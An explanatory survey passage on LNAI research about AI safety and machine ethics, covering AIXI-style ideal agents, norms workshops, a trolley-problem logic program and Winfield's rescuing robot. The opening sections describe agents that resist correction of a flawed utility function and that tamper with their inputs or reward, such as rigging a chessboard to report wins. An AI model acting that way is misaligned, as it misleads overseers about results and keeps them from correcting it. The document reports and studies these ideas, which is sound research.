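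Hibbard had already proved that an optimal policy without self-modification exists. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, which is more useful for safety because it leaves the agent no equally good but dangerous alternative.

Stable goals also have drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. It may also switch off its own learning or exploration if either lowers its expected utility. The theorem also doesn't prevent the agent from deceiving itself through its inputs. For example, the chess program won't rewrite its goal, but it might rig the chessboard software to report wins.

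### Do results about ideal agents apply to real ones?

Most of these agents could never run on a computer, and current AI systems are trained neural networks that nobody has programmed to maximise an explicit utility function. Results about these agents may therefore not hold for current systems. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) acknowledge part of this gap, noting that developers now train frontier systems mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), though reinforcement learning still plays an important role.

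The theory also has an internal problem. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also showed that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no alternative does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. These results make it less clear that AIXI is the ideal that real agents would approach.

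Several authors anticipated the first objection. Ring and Orseau replied that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of computable ones. Everitt and colleagues similarly described perfect rationality as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems may approach. Fallenstein and Soares admitted that using formal logic to reason about the physical world is unrealistic, but expected similar problems to arise without it. They pointed out that almost the same procrastination paradox had arisen in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs.

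These replies work better for some results than for others. The delusion-box argument needs only an agent that compares expected rewards and knows it can fake them, not unlimited computing power. A trained network may do neither, but training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. If a network happens to tamper with its reward and gets 1 instead of 0.6, training will push it towards tampering, even if it never planned to cheat. The Löbian obstacle is further from current practice, because it affects systems that require a proof before changing themselves, and neural networks are not trained that way.

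### Who took up the ideas?

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, soon cited two of the AGI-11 papers, Dewey's and Ring and Orseau's, for the danger that a reward maximiser may wirehead, and excluded such agents from their account of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion of value learning, called Dewey's paper "the main thing written on it in the field of AI safety". The work on agents inside their environment became a separate research topic, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed in *Embedded Agency*. They wrote that such an agent must use models small enough to fit inside the world it is modelling, and must reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can work against each other.

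Readers could often find these ideas elsewhere before the LNAI volumes were published. Tyler (2011) shared a draft of Dewey's paper in an internet discussion group by April 2011, months before the conference. Another member, Curt Welch, agreed that reward maximisers would succumb to wireheading but complained that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines without using the term. The published abstract uses it. MIRI's *Two papers accepted to AGI-15* notes that the reflective-oracle paper had already appeared as a technical report. Everitt and colleagues put their longer version online about two months before AGI-16.

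In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that AIXI really does fail in ways earlier critics had claimed. Their AGI-25 paper, *Value Under Ignorance*, extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because a utility function that users can specify might help with alignment. The extension exposes an ambiguity in how to interpret AIXI's probabilities, which don't add up to 1 because some programs it considers stop making predictions partway. Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst.

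The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction each time. With each step weighted half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability represents death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it represents ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, because that is the lowest reward in the example. The risky policy is then worth 4/3 by the paper's definitions, so the agent takes the risk. They call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep", and they don't claim to have justified assuming the worst.

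Zhaowei Zhang and colleagues' AGI-25 paper is about testing the values of language models. People already use these systems, so researchers can check the paper's conclusions by experiment. The AIXI papers are a different kind of safety research, whose conclusions are meant to hold even for agents nobody has built.

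## What machine ethics work has the series carried?

LNAI appears to have no volume with "machine ethics" in its title. Its papers on the subject are in general conference proceedings and in the volumes of three workshops, on norms for software agents, the engineering of values, and explainable AI. Marija Slavkovik, a machine ethics researcher at the University of Bergen, contributed an invited paper to the norms workshop in 2021. Its title, listed in dblp's *COINE 2021*, raises the question of whether machine ethics is "just" normative multi-agent systems, the study of programs that interact under shared rules. If it is, that would help explain why the series seems to have no separate volume for it.

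### The workshop volumes

The norms workshop is called COINE (Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics). It ran for years as COIN, until the organisers added ethics to the name in 2020. According to the call for papers in CoMSES Net's *COINE 2026*, 17 volumes have appeared in LNAI under the two names. A norm in this field is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Typical papers deal with how agents enforce norms and punish violations, and how social order emerges among them.

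VALE, the workshop on value engineering, began in 2023 and is closer to machine ethics. Its first volume, *Value Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Osman and Steels (2024), covers how to represent values inside an AI system, how to tell whether an existing system's behaviour matches human values, and how to design or learn policies that respect them. EXTRAAMAS, which has run since 2019, is about AI systems that can explain their decisions to people or to each other, and ethics is only one of its themes.

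| Workshop | LNAI volume | Published | Papers | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIN 2017 and COINE 2020 | 12298 | 2021 | 10 | 20 |
| COINE 2021 | 13239 | 2022 | 9 | 12 |
| COINE 2022 | 13549 | 2022 | 14 | 15 |
| COINE 2024 | 15398 | 2025 | 9 | 10 |
| VALE 2023 | 14520 | 2024 | 16 | not stated |
| VALE 2024 | 15356 | 2025 | 16 | not stated |
| EXTRAAMAS 2024 | 14847 | 2024 | 13 | 25 |
| EXTRAAMAS 2025 | 15936 | 2026 | 13 | 23 |

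The COINE books share the title *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms, and Ethics for Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*. Springer lists volumes XIII (2021), XIV (2022), XV (2022) and XVII (2025) in LNAI, along with the 2024 EXTRAAMAS book, *Explainable and Transparent AI and Multi-Agent Systems* (2024). Springer's page for the first VALE volume mentions only LNCS, but a library record gives the book an LNAI number. Library records also list the second VALE volume (2025) and the 2025 EXTRAAMAS book, *Explainable, Trustworthy, and Responsible AI and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in LNAI.

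Two COINE volumes are missing from the table. The dblp bibliography lists the 2023 volume as LNCS 14002. The 2025 volume, edited by Tzeng, Dell’Anna and Sichman (2026), has eight papers chosen from 16 submissions.

COINE's acceptance rates look very high, especially the nine papers out of ten in 2024. Some of the selection may have happened earlier, because the organisers consider only papers already presented at the workshop.

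The eight volumes in the table contain 100 papers, but probably most of them aren't about machine ethics in the strict sense. For example, a paper on explaining a classifier's output to a user may help people judge a machine without giving the machine any ethical considerations to act on. Two earlier papers from general LNAI proceedings fit the definition much better.

### Trolley dilemmas as a logic program

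In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2007), Pereira and Saptawijaya turned six versions of the trolley problem into computer programs. They presented the work at EPIA, the Portuguese conference on artificial intelligence. Springer lists the proceedings, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2007), as LNAI volume 4874.

In every version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can save them by an action that kills one person. Most people accept some of these actions and reject others. Their answers fit the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good but forbids it as the means to that good.

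The program begins with the available decisions and works out where each one leads. Standing by always ends in five deaths. If the bystander diverts the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing, the program records that the five are saved with one unintentional killing, written `ni_kill(1)`. If the bystander pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, it records an intentional killing, `i_kill(1)`. Two rules then exclude the second action:

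`intentional_killing <- end(save_men, i_kill(Y))`

`falsum <- intentional_killing`

The arrow means "if". The first rule defines an intentional killing as any ending in which the five are saved and someone is killed as the means. The second makes intentional killing imply a falsehood. The system discards every scenario that contains a contradiction, so it rules out pushing the man before it compares any numbers. The ban therefore holds however many people the trolley threatens.

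A preference rule then ranks the remaining options by deaths. If more people would die when the person stands by than when the person acts, the program drops standing by; otherwise it drops the action. In the side-track case, five die if the person stands by and one dies if the person acts, so the program throws the switch. In a tie, such as one person on each track, it would stand by.

| Case | How the one person dies | Most people's judgement | Program's decision |
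|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Standing on the side track | Permissible | Throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Pushed into the trolley's path to stop it | Impermissible | Push a rock instead, if there is one |
| Loop track | Used as the obstacle that slows the trolley | Impermissible | Use a rock instead, if there is one |
| Man in front | Standing in front of the object that slows it | Permissible | Throw the switch |
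| Drop man | Dropped onto the track to stop it | Impermissible | Stand by |
| Collapse bridge | Standing on a bridge that is brought down to stop it | Permissible | Throw the switch |

The program's decisions match the majority's judgement in all six cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds because Pereira and Saptawijaya modelled each case separately and defined an appropriate decision as one that matches both most people's judgement and the principle. They also wrote the rules that label a killing intentional or unintentional, which is the hard part of applying double effect. The program shows that a computer can apply the principle consistently once someone has described the situation in the right terms, but not that it could work out those terms itself.

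In one variant, Pereira and Saptawijaya asked what the program would do if either a man or a rock, but not both, stood on the footbridge. The usual preference rule would have compared standing by when the man is there with pushing the rock, although those options belong to different situations. They had to replace it with a rule that rejects standing by only when the rock is there. The program then gave the sensible answers, which were to stand by if the man is there and push if the rock is.

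An advantage of this method is that anyone who can read the code can see exactly why the program refused an action. A follow-up, *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2015 EPIA conference (LNAI 9273).

### A robot that steps in

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a physical robot. They presented the paper at TAROS, a British robotics conference, and Springer confirms that the proceedings, *Advances in Autonomous Robotics Systems*, are LNAI volume 8717.

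Their robot, called A, has a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what will happen to the robot and to others nearby after each action it might take. To explain the idea, Winfield and colleagues imagined a robot and a person near a hole in the ground, and scored the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
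| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person, even at some risk to itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a minor collision is better than letting the person fall.

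The experiment used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. Robot A's simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time and restarted every half second. Each cycle therefore allowed 300 seconds of simulated time, enough to simulate ten seconds of each of about 30 actions.

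When A was alone in the arena, it reached its goal in every run without falling into the hole. Whenever H headed for the hole, A rescued it by leaving its own route and driving close enough to make H swerve away, and then carried on to its goal.

Winfield and colleagues then added a third robot, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. A saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent, which correspond to 19 and 3 runs. It saved neither in the other 14. The simulator gave A no basis for choosing between the two robots, and in the failed run that Winfield and colleagues describe, A tried to rescue both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2*, called this behaviour "dithering".

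The successes were largely luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so A sometimes detected danger to one of them first and went to help it. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a simple tie-breaking rule, such as "always save the one on the left", because they thought the choice should be made on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That was reasonable, but it leaves the robot with no way to choose in the kind of case that Pereira and Saptawijaya's program was built to decide.

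The experiment also made A's task easier than a real rescue would be. An external tracking system gave A the others' positions, the simulator already contained a map of the arena, and A assumed that H would keep going in a straight line. Critics have objected that robots like this one are "safety plus" machines, built on a wider idea of safety but without ethics. In *Machine Ethics*, an editorial for a journal's special issue, Winfield, Michael and colleagues replied that pulling a distracted child back from a hole is a moral act as well as a safe one. They granted that robots have no intentions, but argued that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions.

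That reply would also make a car's airbag ethical, so it doesn't settle much. The editorial takes a more modest claim from a moral philosopher, that the robot can attend to consequences, which are one kind of moral consideration. The experiment supports that claim. The editorial counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including this one, so LNAI published an early and rare example.

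### What language models have changed

In both experiments people supplied the ethics by hand, as rules in one and danger scores in the other. Some recent workshop papers start from text instead. The COINE 2024 volume has a section on norms and large language models, and RankDBLP lists Amanul Haque and Munindar Singh's "Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT" among the volume's contents. In that approach, a chatbot extracts norms from existing documents, so a programmer doesn't have to encode each one.

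Using a chatbot to extract norms could remove a serious bottleneck, since few real institutions have their rules available as logic programs. But if the chatbot mistakes a prohibition for a permission, even a perfectly reliable reasoning program will apply the wrong rule. To catch such errors, users have to compare the extracted norms with the contract, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's readers could check a few lines of code.

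The workshops' programmes have also moved toward language models. COINE 2025 had a section on language models and social reasoning, and EXTRAAMAS 2025 had one on language models and generative AI.

### Other places to publish

The first meeting held under the name "machine ethics" took place outside the series. Michael and Susan Anderson organised it in 2005 as a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, for the scientific society AAAI. The papers AAAI lists range from the philosophy of robots' moral status to a project for a utilitarian household robot, "Utilibot". Pereira and Saptawijaya cited two of the symposium's papers in 2007.

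AAAI published those papers itself, but according to Robophilosophy's *AI and Society*, organisers of its spring symposia have had to arrange their own proceedings since 2019. Other meetings have done without a publisher. *Machine Ethics and Machine Law*, held in Cracow in 2016, issued its own electronic proceedings.

AAAI's 2026 conference in Singapore included a Machine Ethics Workshop on 26 January. In *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues credit the 2005 symposium with starting the field in computer science. They received 23 submissions and accepted 11, nine long and two short. They dropped one long paper from the proceedings because its authors didn't attend, leaving ten.

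The workshop covered formal verification, which tries to prove that a system obeys its rules, and "emergent" ethics, which studies how moral behaviour might arise among interacting AI systems. One invited speaker, Elizaveta Tennant, argued for combining the two by pairing learning with formal constraints, because a language model that learns from examples may copy moral behaviour without understanding what is at stake.

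The proceedings came out on 3 February, eight days after the meeting, in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, an open-access series. Authors kept their copyright, and the licence lets anyone copy and reuse the preface if they give credit. The COINE 2024 proceedings took about ten months to come out, and the e-book costs $44.99.

The delay gives COINE's authors time to revise and extend their papers in light of the workshop's discussion. They also get Springer's indexing and a familiar series name, which may matter to a university that counts publications. According to the COINE 2021 website, the workshop had a B rating in CORE, an Australasian ranking of computer science conferences.

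Stricter selection is harder to claim as an advantage. The CEUR workshop accepted 48 per cent of its submissions, far below COINE's rate in 2024 and close to COINE's rate in 2025. Under the COINE 2026 call for papers, each paper gets at least two reviewers, one fewer than Springer's current guidelines require, though the revised papers may get further review. In its 2026 call for papers, VALE expects one author of every submission to review at least one other paper.

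Authors can avoid part of the trade-off by posting a free copy. The organisers of VALE 2023 planned to put the papers on preprint servers before the meeting, and the Springer volume followed in 2024. Moral Machines (2009), a blog on machine ethics, lists Pereira and Saptawijaya's LNAI paper as the short version, alongside a summary in a logic programming newsletter and a chapter due to appear in the Andersons' book *Machine Ethics*.

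The book chapter made the work easier to discover, which free copies don't do. Someone browsing for work on machine ethics would have little reason to open *Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, where the trolley paper is one of 58, but would easily find a book named after the field.
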